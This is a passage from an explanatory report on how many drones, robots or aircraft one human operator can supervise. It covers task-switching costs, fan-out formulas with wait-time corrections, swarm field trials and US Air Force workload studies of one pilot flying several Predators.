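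Adding vehicles can also leave an operator knowing less about each one before she switches to it, even if the switch itself takes no longer. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six expert drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of the city. The experimenters paused each seven-minute run three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. Average scores for questions about the drones' status fell from 0.86 (1 is perfect) with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Larger fleets also had more faults, so the pilots had more to remember. The experimenters did not time the switches, but a pilot who has lost track of a drone presumably has more to find out when it needs help.

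The time needed to switch may also depend on the kind of vehicle. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to watch for other vehicles converging on either an automated car or a drone. Participants reported lower situation awareness and higher workload with the drone, where danger could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions around the car. They watched only one vehicle at a time, so the experiment does not measure switching, but it suggests that a single 30-second allowance might be too long for a ground vehicle and too short for an aircraft in busy airspace.

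### How many switches a request needs

The arithmetic above includes only one reorientation per request, but an operator may have to return to the same vehicle several times. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people had two minutes to guide between one and four automated cars through roadworks, with all requests arriving at once. At the standard zoom, each car needed at least three inputs if participants picked from paths the software offered, seven if they placed waypoints and ten if they drew the path with a mouse.

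With four cars, picking paths therefore takes at least 12 inputs, which leaves ten seconds for each, including any change of car. Drawing paths takes 40, which leaves three seconds for each. Participants could reduce the number of inputs by zooming out, but they still resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw. Colley and colleagues conclude that one person can handle several requests at once but performs worse. The results show why an interface that lets the operator settle a request in one visit is valuable, but they don't measure the switching cost, because simultaneous requests would cause waiting even if switching took no time.

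The choice of the next vehicle may also affect the switching cost. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible Guidance* reanalyses experiments in which software directed people to robots in a demonstrably better order but did not improve their performance. The researchers first suspected that people switch less effectively when they have not chosen to. Their new data suggested that distance might matter, with freely chosen switches working better when the robots were close together. If so, a schedule that sends the operator back and forth across the map could lose some of the benefit of its better order because the operator has to reorient.

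### Displays that ease the change

Lefebvre and colleagues, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tried to reduce the switching cost with a transition display, which replaces the direct cut from one aircraft's camera to another's with a 6.5-second sequence. The display fades into computer-generated imagery and pulls back from the old scene, then jumps to a wide view of the new area and zooms in towards the new camera's target. In a preliminary test with 12 volunteers, people recalled the direction of coloured flags on the ground better after a straight approach to the target than after a curved one, although they did not rate the straight approach any higher.

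Thirteen people then tried the transition while supervising four simulated aircraft. Each completed eight runs of about 12 minutes, four with the transition and four with an ordinary cut between cameras. After some switches, they had to find an enemy tank and mark it. This took 28.7 seconds with the transition and 22.6 seconds without it.

The difference arose because participants liked to zoom out before they looked for the tank. With the ordinary cut, they did this during the 6.5 seconds before timing began. The transition's length was not counted, because timing began only after it ended. But it ended fully zoomed in, and participants then spent more than five seconds zooming out again. When Lefebvre and colleagues measured from the moment the camera was fully zoomed out, participants were 2.3 seconds faster with the transition, but that difference could have been due to chance.

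There was clearer evidence that the transition helped people get their bearings. With it, their first camera movement was about 12 degrees closer to the right direction. They also rated their situation awareness higher, but their answers to questions about the mission, such as which type of tank they had marked first, showed no improvement. Participants made five errors with the transition and four without, so few that an improvement would have been hard to detect.

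The corrected time is a fair test of the idea, but the uncorrected time is closer to what an operator would experience, because without the transition she can use those seconds to zoom out. A transition that ended on a wide view might keep the better sense of direction and avoid the penalty. It would still need to save at least as much time as it adds, which is almost two minutes an hour at 6.5 seconds for each of 18 requests.

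A display that helps an operator turn to one vehicle faster can make it harder to return to the others. Early versions of Xu and colleagues' display automatically centred on the selected drone, turned, zoomed in and followed it. This sped up the switch, but pilots said it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission. The final version moves more gently and marks the selected drone from above.

A view of the terrain also leaves out what the vehicle has been doing. *What happened while I was away?* proposes showing this during the transition, as films and video games orient their audience between scenes. For the coastal operator, seeing what East has done in the last few minutes may be more useful than seeing the sea around it.

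### Picking up an interrupted task

When the operator turns to East, she also leaves another task unfinished. Chen and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Cummings in which instant messages drew participants' attention away from simulated Tomahawk missiles. They had less situation awareness when they returned to the missiles.

Chen and colleagues, drawing on Donald Norman's account of how people carry out actions, write that interruptions are most disruptive while someone is forming a plan or judging its result. An alert that arrives while the operator is comparing two routes for North may force her to start the comparison again. The same alert would disrupt her little a minute later, when she has sent the route and seen North follow it. Chen and colleagues therefore advise designers to interrupt the main task only in emergencies or when workload is low. However, a vehicle waits longer when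 the software holds back its alert, and a thirty-second veto period leaves hardly any time for such a delay.

Researchers have tested several aids for resuming an interrupted task. Ratwani and others shrank the interrupting task's window by about 75 percent so that it covered less of the main task. People resumed the main task significantly faster, and eye-tracking showed that they returned more accurately to where they had left off.

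This helps when the main task has not changed in the meantime, but a supervisor's vehicles keep moving. St. John and others blanked the screen for 30 or 120 seconds while participants monitored about 50 aircraft in a naval exercise. A list of changes linked to the map helped participants recover, but they did worse with a video replay than with no aid. Scott and others had more success with replays, especially when the situation was difficult. Their replays either ran at ten times normal speed or used bookmarks for individual events.

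Design may explain the conflicting results for replay, as Scott and others argued, but any replay takes time to watch. At ten times normal speed, a two-minute absence takes 12 seconds to review and a nine-minute absence takes 54, which is longer than the reorientation in the worked example. With a list, an operator can instead skim and stop as soon as she finds what she needs.

### Is an operator who glances between screens idle?

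Between requests, the coastal operator looks from North's video to the map, then to the fuel readings and South's video, without touching anything for 40 seconds. One pilot in the study by Xu and colleagues described a similar routine with larger fleets: "I have to keep switching, like, mentally, going through a checklist."

Suppose an operator looks over the displays for several aircraft for 40 seconds without clicking the mouse. If she is monitoring the aircraft, she is working for staffing purposes, because monitoring is part of the job. She is also switching attention with every glance from one aircraft to another. Each switch takes little effort as long as the aircraft are doing what she expected, but it takes more when something looks wrong and she has to work out why. She may also be idle, looking at the screens while thinking about something else. A log of her mouse clicks would be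 the same in all of these cases.

Researchers can use clicks to estimate the total switching cost by comparing how long an action takes after a change of task with how long it takes when the task stays the same. This is less simple outside a laboratory, where operators choose when to switch. If they tend to leave one vehicle because another is in serious trouble, the tasks that follow switches will be harder, and the comparison will overstate the cost.

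A log does not show how that total divides into its parts, because it does not record when the operator noticed East's alert, stopped thinking about North or understood East's situation. Her first click on East may come before she understands the situation, if she is opening a menu to find out more, or after she has read for half a minute. Clicks also do not show that she has carried over a false assumption from another aircraft, unless it leads to a visible mistake.

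Eye-tracking fills some of these gaps. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) gave pilots increasing numbers of drones to control, asked them where particular drones were and measured how long their gaze took to respond. This comes close to isolating one part of a switch, knowing where to look. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) recorded where 24 novices looked, their blinks and their pupil size during a simulated air traffic control task, to study workload and moment-to-moment attention. Lim, Choi and colleagues, in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, built gaze data into the control station so that its functions could respond to where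 the operator was looking.

But because of change blindness, an operator can look at a display and miss a change on it. Experimenters usually have to ask her what she has understood, and stopping a real mission to do so is rarely practical.

The gap affects staffing figures. If a unit's software starts timing at the operator's first command to each vehicle, it will count the 30 seconds she spends reading beforehand as free time. With 18 requests an hour, the log will show her as 60 percent busy when the true figure is 75 percent.

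## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

A commander planning a watch needs a number of vehicles per operator, and the usual way to calculate one is the fan-out. Robotics researchers devised the formula for teams of identical ground robots:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each aircraft can fly for 10 minutes without help and then needs 2 minutes of the operator's time. While the first aircraft flies without help, she can help five others for 2 minutes each, finishing just as the first needs her again. The fan-out is 10 / 2 + 1, or six aircraft.

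With six aircraft, however, she has no free time. Each one takes 2 minutes out of every 12, so six take all of it. An operator supervising the full fan-out has no free time whatever the neglect and interaction times, because fan-out is the number of vehicles at which utilisation reaches 100 percent. Several studies found slower responses at around 70 percent utilisation, and a unit that wanted to keep her below that level would give her about four aircraft (0.7 × 6 = 4.2).

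Even the figure of six vehicles assumes an operator more efficient than any real operator could be. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that the formula assumes vehicles request help one at a time and get it immediately. It also assumes that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs her and always turns to the right one.

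### Adding the time vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding wait time to interaction time:

corrected fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

They distinguish three kinds of waiting. A vehicle waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what to do; in the queue, while she is busy with another vehicle; and unnoticed, when she does not realise that it needs help. Interaction time already includes the first kind, so the correction adds only the other two. If these add 2 minutes on average, the fan-out in the example drops from 6 to 10 / (2 + 2) + 1, or 3.5.

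The original formula limits how busy the operator is, but the corrected one limits how many aircraft are in difficulty at once. Waiting therefore reduces her capacity, even though a waiting aircraft takes up none of her time. Each aircraft now has a cycle of 14 minutes and spends 4 of them below standard. With 3.5 aircraft, an average of one is waiting for help or receiving it at any moment, and the operator is busy only half the time.

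The correction is circular because wait time depends on the number of vehicles, which the formula is supposed to predict. The loop model described earlier, in which a waiting vehicle sends no further requests, shows how much this matters. The figures below assume that neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed, with means of 10 and 2 minutes respectively, and that the operator notices every request.

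| Aircraft in the test | Utilisation | Mean wait | Corrected fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.3 minutes | 5.3 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 minutes | 4.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 4.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 minutes | 3.5 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 3.1 |

A unit that tested its operator with two aircraft would conclude that she could supervise five, but if it tested her with six, it would conclude that she could supervise three. The prediction matches the number tested only when that number is four. Reports of a corrected fan-out should therefore include the number of aircraft tested.

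### The experiment behind the correction

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in their experiment with four simulated strike aircraft. Nine of the 12 participants were active-duty officers or members of an officer training corps, and nine had pilot experience, but none had operated drones in service. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to pass a practice mission. The aircraft then followed a prepared plan to destroy air-defence targets, and participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened. They also answered questions from a simulated superior officer.

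Each participant used one of four versions of the software:

- The manual version listed targets and times in a table, and participants armed and fired the weapons themselves.
- The passive version showed the same information as a timeline.
- The active version also highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and recommended a target to postpone.
- The superactive version used the plain timeline but armed and fired through management by exception, with a veto period of 30 seconds.

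Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. Participants spent less time on each problem with the two most automated versions. The extra replanning events lengthened both the queues and the unnoticed waits.

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 to 72 percent of the waiting. The waiting time includes periods when the participant was already working on the aircraft, so the unnoticed share of the delay before help began would be even higher.

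Cummings and Mitchell then calculated the fan-out for the busier session with and without the waits. Including the waits lowered the fan-out by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the version of the software, with the smallest drop under automatic firing. By the corrected figure, participants with the workload forecasts could not effectively control even the four aircraft they had.

The forecasts were meant to prevent this kind of overload, but participants worked on the predicted bottlenecks when they had nothing else to do, and the design of the task probably encouraged them to continue. The software looked for the best local change, so following its advice sometimes removed one conflict and created another. Postponing one target also changed when the aircraft would reach later ones. Participants also had reason to act early, because a request to postpone was almost certain to succeed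 15 minutes ahead and had no chance just before the deadline. There was nearly always another improvement to attempt, so participants used up the spare time in which they might have noticed a problem, and they lost track of the aircraft.

Each version had only three participants, so one person with a poor scheduling strategy could have changed a version's average considerably. Cummings and Mitchell caution that the small sample limits how far the results generalise. Participants may also have noticed some of the problems counted as unnoticed, and been inactive because they were thinking about them. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so its waits in seconds do not translate directly to a real mission. The finding that unnoticed problems can matter more than queues is more useful than the exact percentages.

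### Does the formula predict what people can manage?

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested both formulas against people's performance. Twelve people sent teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. When a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a sensor image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", along with any robots still inside.

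Participants collected more objects as the team grew from two to six robots, but they collected no more with eight than with six. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

The original formula's prediction depended on the size of the team that supplied the measurements, because neglect time changed drastically with team size. Participants with only two robots had time to interfere and often changed a robot's route before it needed help. Those with eight tended to leave each robot alone until it reached its goal. Robots in larger teams also travelled deeper into the maze, which took longer. The formula's predictions fell within the right range when Crandall and Cummings used measurements from teams of six or eight, but were too low when they used measurements from smaller teams.

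Neglect time depends partly on how the operator behaves. A trial with two aircraft may underestimate how long they could manage alone, because an operator with time to spare will look for ways to improve what the aircraft are doing. These interventions may benefit the mission, but they make the aircraft seem to need more help than they do.

Adding wait time made the predictions more consistent, because in larger teams the longer waits offset the longer neglect times. It also made the predictions too low. Cummings and Mitchell intended the corrected formula as an upper limit, but people in this experiment did best with more robots than it allowed.

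Xu and colleagues used a version of the formula to choose the fleet sizes for their 2026 study of expert drone pilots. In preliminary tests, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a fan-out of 10.6. By the same arithmetic, fifteen drones would need 141 percent of a pilot's time.

The pilots managed fifteen by doing less for each drone. With five, they could reroute drones to finish the smaller buildings first, but one pilot said that with fifteen he had little capacity left for strategy and gave priority to safety. Much of the work counted in the calculation was optional, so pilots could drop it when they ran out of time.

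Whether fifteen drones were too many depends on what counts as success. The average number of points each drone inspected fell from 39.6 with five drones to 38.2 with ten and 32.1 with fifteen. The whole fleet therefore inspected about 198, 382 and 482 points. Total output kept rising even beyond the fleet's theoretical limit, so a commander interested only in output would choose fifteen. But as noted earlier, the pilots' knowledge of the drones' status declined sharply between five and ten drones, so a commander who needed the operator to know why a drone had stopped would choose five.

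One pilot called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it," and would use fifteen only in a simulator. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 drones per operator as an upper bound when the drones are reliable, and consider five to ten more realistic. Real drones with poor radio links would probably need more help from the operator than the simulated ones.

According to Aerospace America, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center showed operators static mock-ups of displays for ten vehicles, and the operators worried about the amount of information. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. One consultant took the work as evidence that more than four aircraft would be problematic. However, Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number depends on what the operator has to do. The operators'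 opinions about a static display are a good reason to redesign it but weak evidence for a limit of four.

### Teams of different vehicles

The fan-out formula applies only to identical vehicles, but a commander can calculate the workload of a mixed team by adding up the share of the operator's time that each vehicle takes. Each aircraft in the example takes a sixth of the operator's time. Suppose she also supervises survey boats that can work alone for 36 minutes and then need 4 minutes of help, so each takes a tenth of her time. Three aircraft and two boats would keep her busy 70 percent of the time.

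Averaging the vehicles' times before calculating fan-out understates the operator's load because it ignores how much more often the aircraft need help. The five vehicles have a mean neglect time of 20.4 minutes and a mean interaction time of 2.8 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 8.3 and suggests that she would be only 60 percent busy.

Adding up the share of the operator's time that each vehicle needs shows how busy she is, but not how long vehicles wait for her. A boat's 4-minute task delays a waiting aircraft longer than another aircraft's 2-minute task would, and switching between different kinds of vehicle may take her more time. Nehme and Cummings add that operators of mixed teams have more ways to divide their attention. These operators decide how often to intervene, how long to work on each vehicle, which one to help next and whether to treat several as a group. Two operators with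 the same vehicles could therefore get quite different results.

In Nehme and Cummings's computer simulation of these choices, the effect of replacing identical vehicles with a mixed team depended heavily on whether the change made the operator more or less busy. Mixed teams that made the operator less busy could perform better under some strategies. This suggests that variety is not harmful in itself, though the simulated operator followed fixed rules and real operators may not.

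### Would better autonomy remove the limit?

If software could run each aircraft without the operator's attention for an hour instead of 10 minutes, the fan-out would rise from six to 31. An operator who still supervised only four aircraft would be busy about 13 percent of the time. On this view, nobody needs to plan for spare capacity because engineers will eventually provide it.

But longer neglect time gives the operator spare capacity only if the commander does not use it to add vehicles. An operator supervising 31 aircraft is again busy every minute, even though each aircraft is far more independent than before. Someone still has to decide how much of the improvement should go toward a larger fleet and how much toward spare time for the operator.

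Longer neglect time also does not shorten the wait once a vehicle needs help. If that wait stays at 2 minutes, the corrected fan-out for aircraft that can fly alone for an hour is 16, which is 48 percent below the original formula's 31. With a neglect time of 10 minutes, the same wait reduced the fan-out by 42 percent. Better autonomy still lets one operator supervise many more vehicles, but waiting reduces the fan-out by a slightly larger percentage.

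Cummings and Mitchell's participants failed to notice problems even under management by exception, when the aircraft armed and fired by themselves. These lapses caused the 36 percent drop in predicted capacity. They are good evidence that automating routine actions is not enough to keep an operator aware of everything else.

It is weaker evidence against autonomy in general. The software in that experiment took over arming and firing, but participants still had to reroute aircraft and respond to unexpected events. If software could also handle most of those events, the operator would have fewer problems to miss. The automatic version had the smallest drop of the four, which suggests that autonomy helps. It is unclear how often a vehicle will encounter a problem its software cannot resolve, and whether the operator will find out in time.

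### One person and a hundred robots

A commander can also supervise more vehicles by giving orders to groups. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in a programme called CODE. DARPA reported in 2019 that military drones normally needed at least one operator each. In CODE, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

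DARPA's OFFSET programme planned for far more vehicles, in swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from a field exercise at an Army urban training site in Kentucky in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a miniature of the site. Small drones and ground robots searched the streets and buildings for printed codes that represented enemies, explosives and intelligence.

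What counted as "100 vehicles" varied between shifts. On 16 November, the team put 91 real vehicles in the launch area, and 74 of them set out within the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander used 103 different vehicles after that. Many drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before they needed a new battery, so a vehicle counted in the total was not necessarily in the air. The next day, more than 100 vehicles had orders at the same time, but all of them were simulated. Two commanders shared the largest swarm, which had 190 vehicles, 50 of them simulated.

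*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system and sets a goal of one operator commanding more than 150 vehicles. That figure also counts vehicles under command, and the number that need separate decisions may be very different.

The commander gave most orders as "tactics," such as surveying a building, and software could choose suitable vehicles and plan their routes. The opening mission plan on 16 November contained eight tactics for dozens of vehicles, so the commander's initial work was closer to supervising eight groups than 91 separate robots.

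Grouping vehicles works only while they rarely need individual attention. Suppose an operator has four groups of ten drones, and each group needs 2 minutes of instructions in every 12. The groups take up 67 percent of her time. If each drone also has a fault just once every two hours, and each fault takes her 2 minutes to resolve, the 40 drones need another 80 minutes in every 120, or another 67 percent. She would be saturated, because the total is more than all of her time.

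One person directed the swarm in the exercise, but software and other people dealt with many such problems. Blocked vehicles tried to find their own way out, and drones that a simulated enemy had disabled flew back to the launch area, where team members changed batteries and "revived" them by walking past with a transmitter. Others watched for safety or ran the software that sent out the commander's instructions.

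Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and noise. About 3 percent of the 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts exceeded the overload threshold. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when important visitors were watching, 16 percent exceeded it. Stress may explain part of the difference, because it affects heart rate and breathing.

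These percentages are probably less precise than they look. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which they expected to be a main part of the job. They instead used an average value from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Because this value was constant, the estimates could have missed overload when the display became crowded. The measure also does not show how long vehicles waited or how many problems the commander overlooked.

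The moments of overload are more informative than the overall percentage. The longest, at 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came during network failures, when the commander was trying to give orders to just 30 simulated vehicles. The highest estimate came on 16 November, while the same commander was trying to find out which drones were blocked and whether others had returned because they had finished or because an enemy had disabled them. Both commanders also found it hard to choose vehicles individually. One said that when they could not rely on the software to do this, they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for anything higher-level.

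One person can therefore manage a large swarm while its automation works, but be overloaded by a much smaller one when the automation fails. The only two commanders had helped develop the system since 2017, so a newly trained soldier might have more trouble. In a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams herself called the work a first step and not "a final solution."

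The size of a swarm can also change during a mission as vehicles fail or join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* by showing 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Gaining or losing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Participants were less accurate when the swarm had just grown by eight drones than when it had already been at the new size in the previous clip, and more accurate when it had just shrunk by eight.

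After small reductions in the number of vehicles, participants tended to rate their workload as equal to or higher than their usual rating for the new number, so removing a few vehicles may not bring the full relief immediately. Hunt and colleagues caution that in practice software could do most of this monitoring, and operators would spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems. Even so, an operator who can follow 20 drones after watching 20 for some time may follow them less well when eight of them have just arrived together.

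## Spare capacity for surges and unexpected events

Fan-out and utilisation describe an operator's average load, which can look comfortable even if one vehicle takes up all of her attention for half an hour. Each of the coastal operator's four aircraft needs 15 percent of her time, so on a quiet watch she is busy 60 percent of the time. If East comes under fire and needs her continuously for 30 minutes, the other three still need 45 percent of her time, which brings total demand to 145 percent. Over a four-hour watch, this surge raises average demand only from 60 to 71 percent.

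Some of the other aircraft's requests, such as reports of new vessels, may pile up until she can deal with them. After half an hour, 13.5 minutes of work is waiting for her. The four aircraft then take 60 percent of her time again, which leaves 40 percent for the backlog, so she needs 34 minutes to clear it. The same event would have very different consequences with a smaller or larger fleet.

| Aircraft | Utilisation on a quiet watch | Backlog after the event | Time to clear it |
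|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 4.5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 45% | 9 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 13.5 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 5 | 75% | 18 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 6 | 90% | 22.5 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |

In general, if each of n aircraft takes a share a of the operator's time and the event lasts time T, she needs T × (n − 1) × a / (1 − na) to catch up. The denominator is her spare capacity on a quiet watch, so the recovery time grows steeply as that capacity shrinks.

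As in the loop model, other requests do not pile up, but surveillance is lost. If neglect times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 17 minutes, each of the other three aircraft has an 83 percent chance of needing help during the half-hour and spends an average of 16 of the 30 minutes waiting.

An operator's own spare capacity shortens the recovery after an event in which one aircraft needs all of her time, but it doesn't help her other aircraft during the event. Even if she had only two aircraft, she couldn't help the second until the first no longer needed her full attention. To cover that period, a unit needs either a second person or aircraft that can operate safely unattended.

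### One pilot for four Predators

The US Air Force faced this problem when it tried to have one pilot fly several MQ-1 Predators, armed surveillance aircraft that can stay in the air for more than 24 hours. SatNews reported that Gen. Norton Schwartz, the Air Force Chief of Staff, called using a separate crew for each Predator "a very Neanderthal way of operating." In May 2009 the Air Force was flying 33 continuous patrols with Predators and the larger MQ-9 Reapers, up from 11 in 2007, and it wanted 50 by 2011.

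Several years earlier, testers in Nevada had flown two Predators from one control station on 12 and 13 September and four on the next two days, according to DefenceTalk's *Predators fly first four ship sorties*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship* reported that the pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three circled, and concluded that one person could control four.

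However, each of the four Predators had its own sensor operator, so five people looked after four aircraft. Tvaryanas (2006), in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, explains that the pilot could mark out a block of airspace within which a sensor operator had limited control of the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lt. Gen. Donald Hoffman, then the Air Force's military deputy for acquisition, said sensor operators could handle simple jobs such as watching a site, and the pilot could easily take over for an airstrike.

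This division of labour works best when little is happening. Tvaryanas reports feedback from testing of the four-aircraft station that "dynamic taskings may require two pilots." Dynamic taskings demand continuous attention, such as following a vehicle as it leaves a compound or watching over troops in a firefight. The flights showed that one pilot could attend to one demanding aircraft while three others circled, but not what would happen if a second aircraft also needed a pilot's continuous attention.

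The prototype station had a second pilot's seat so that an on-call pilot could take over one or more of the aircraft in an emergency or a dynamic tasking, though that pilot would know little about the mission.

When the Air Force presented its long-term plan for uncrewed aircraft in July 2009, Schwartz said it should move towards multi-aircraft control, its term for one pilot flying several aircraft (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*). Mathewson (2009) estimated the savings in *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*. The existing system needed 570 pilots for 50 patrols, with ten for each patrol and another 70 for aircraft flying to and from their patrol areas. Multi-aircraft control, planned for 2012, would need only five pilots per patrol, or 250 in total, a saving of 56 percent. Automating half of the patrols would reduce the total to 150. Mathewson gives this as a saving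 of 64 percent, but 150 is 74 percent fewer than 570.

These figures assume that each station runs two patrols and one aircraft in transit. One pilot could fly up to four aircraft, which leaves room for one more, and the slide includes the label "surge capacity." Mathewson does not define the term, but elsewhere in the briefing "surge" means rapid growth in the number of patrols, so the fourth place was probably meant for an extra aircraft. Filling it would have used up attention that the pilot would need in an emergency. Halving the number of pilots per patrol also left no obvious allowance for on-call staff.

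### How overlapping tasks add up

McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, estimated how much work a pilot would have when controlling multiple unmanned aircraft. Their Air Force Institute of Technology thesis simulates a Predator pilot's shift with IMPRINT, software that the US Army developed to predict workload. In the simulation, flying tasks and messages arrive partly at random, and messages are more frequent during dynamic taskings.

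The software calculates a workload score at each moment. Every task has a rating from 0 to 7 for each channel it uses, such as vision, hearing, thought, speech or fine hand movements. When tasks overlap, the software adds their ratings together, plus a penalty for conflict. Two tasks may conflict within a channel, as when the pilot reads two screens, or between channels, as when she talks while plotting a course.

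In one example from the simulation, updating an aircraft's course scores 12 and a voice call scores 4, but doing both at once scores 23.3 because the conflict between them adds 7.3. Conflict makes up most of the score when more tasks need the same channel. If three chat messages arrive while the pilot is steering one aircraft through a dynamic tasking, the tasks themselves score 33.6 and conflict adds 72.2, for a total of 105.8. Two flying tasks that each score less than 20 can together score 57 or 70 when they overlap, and in one simulated mission a third overlapping task raised the score from 54 to 131.

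These scores have no units, so McGrogan and Schneider needed a way to decide what score was too high. They interviewed ten experienced Predator pilots from the North Dakota Air National Guard, who said that dynamic tasking with one aircraft took all their attention and that they had to pass some communications to other crew members. McGrogan and Schneider therefore simulated 12 hours of dynamic tasking with one aircraft and found that the score was below 58.3 90 percent of the time. They rounded this to 60 and used it as the saturation threshold, the same limit that other studies using IMPRINT had set.

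A score above 60 means the work is about as demanding as the hardest tenth of a mission that pilots find very hard. The threshold is based on pilots' descriptions of their work, not on measurements of when they start to make mistakes.

McGrogan and Schneider then simulated shifts with one to four aircraft. In some shifts, every aircraft was on quiet surveillance throughout, and in others one aircraft had a dynamic tasking for about half an hour.

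| Aircraft | Time above the threshold on a quiet shift | Time above it with one dynamic tasking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 18% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.3% |

With one or two quiet aircraft, the score was below 25 for 91 percent of the time. A pilot with two had no task for nearly 35 percent of the shift, although she would have spent some of that time monitoring and planning. A pilot with four was above the threshold for more than a fifth of the shift even though nothing unusual happened, because routine tasks for different aircraft often coincided.

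The right-hand column understates how hard the dynamic taskings were, because it averages them over the whole shift. The simulated shifts lasted between two and a half and four hours, so a half-hour tasking took up only 12 to 20 percent of a shift. With three aircraft, time above the threshold rose by 13 percentage points, which suggests the pilot spent most of the half-hour above it. With four, her score dipped below the threshold only briefly during the tasking, and McGrogan and Schneider call the workload "completely unmanageable."

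Changeovers, when a pilot takes over aircraft at the start of a shift or passes them on at the end, also lower the averages because they have low scores. They took up 40 percent of one simulated mission with four aircraft. When McGrogan and Schneider left them out, the pilot was above the threshold for 36 percent of the remaining time.

Researchers conclude that one pilot could handle three aircraft if all of them stayed quiet, but only two if one might have a half-hour dynamic tasking. A longer tasking could make even two difficult. Pilots told them that most of these taskings begin without warning during quiet surveillance, so a unit could not simply limit multi-aircraft control to uneventful shifts.

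The percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Each appears to come from a single simulated shift, and chance affected the results. With four aircraft, for example, the highest score was 385 on the quiet shift but only 351 on the shift with a dynamic tasking. McGrogan and Schneider checked the model against pilots' experience only for the one-aircraft case, so the results for two, three and four aircraft are extrapolations.

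The simulated pilot also starts every task as soon as it arrives. A real pilot would leave some messages for later or ask a sensor operator to reposition an aircraft, so her workload would be lower than the simulated score, but whoever sent the messages would have to wait. Time above the threshold is best read as time when she would have to postpone, delegate or drop some work. This may matter little on a quiet mission. During a dynamic tasking, several people may need an answer at once, and a sensor operator without a pilot's training is less able to take over the flying.

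Reducing communication is a promising way to lower the peaks. McGrogan and Schneider compared a demanding four-aircraft mission with and without messages, and removing the messages lowered the average score by 23 points and the highest by 622. No crew could work without communicating, but the result suggests that limiting how many people can contact the pilot directly could help considerably.

### Are the savings worth the extra load?

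In a companion study, McGrogan and Schneider estimated how much multi-aircraft control would reduce the number of pilots needed. They simulated aircraft passing through launch, transit, quiet surveillance, dynamic taskings, emergencies and recovery, and gave each aircraft on a dynamic mission its own pilot. Compared with one aircraft per pilot, the number needed fell by 45 percent with two aircraft per pilot, 60 percent with three and 67 percent with four.

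If every pilot had always flown the full number of aircraft, the savings would have been 50, 67 and 75 percent. The difference is fairly small, so a unit could give demanding aircraft their own pilots and still keep most of the savings. But the study assumed that a pilot could handle any number of quiet aircraft.

A unit that needs 100 pilots with one aircraft each would need 55 with two, 40 with three and 33 with four. Moving from three aircraft to four saves only seven more pilots, but it raises the share of a quiet shift that each pilot spends above the threshold from 4.6 to 21.5 percent. Assigning two aircraft to each pilot achieves two-thirds of the saving from assigning four, without taking the pilot over the threshold on a quiet shift.

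The savings also apply only to pilots. Each Predator still needs a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, who handles communication with the intelligence services. If each aircraft has a crew of three, cutting pilots by 45 percent reduces the total crew by 15 percent, and cutting them by 67 percent reduces it by 22 percent.

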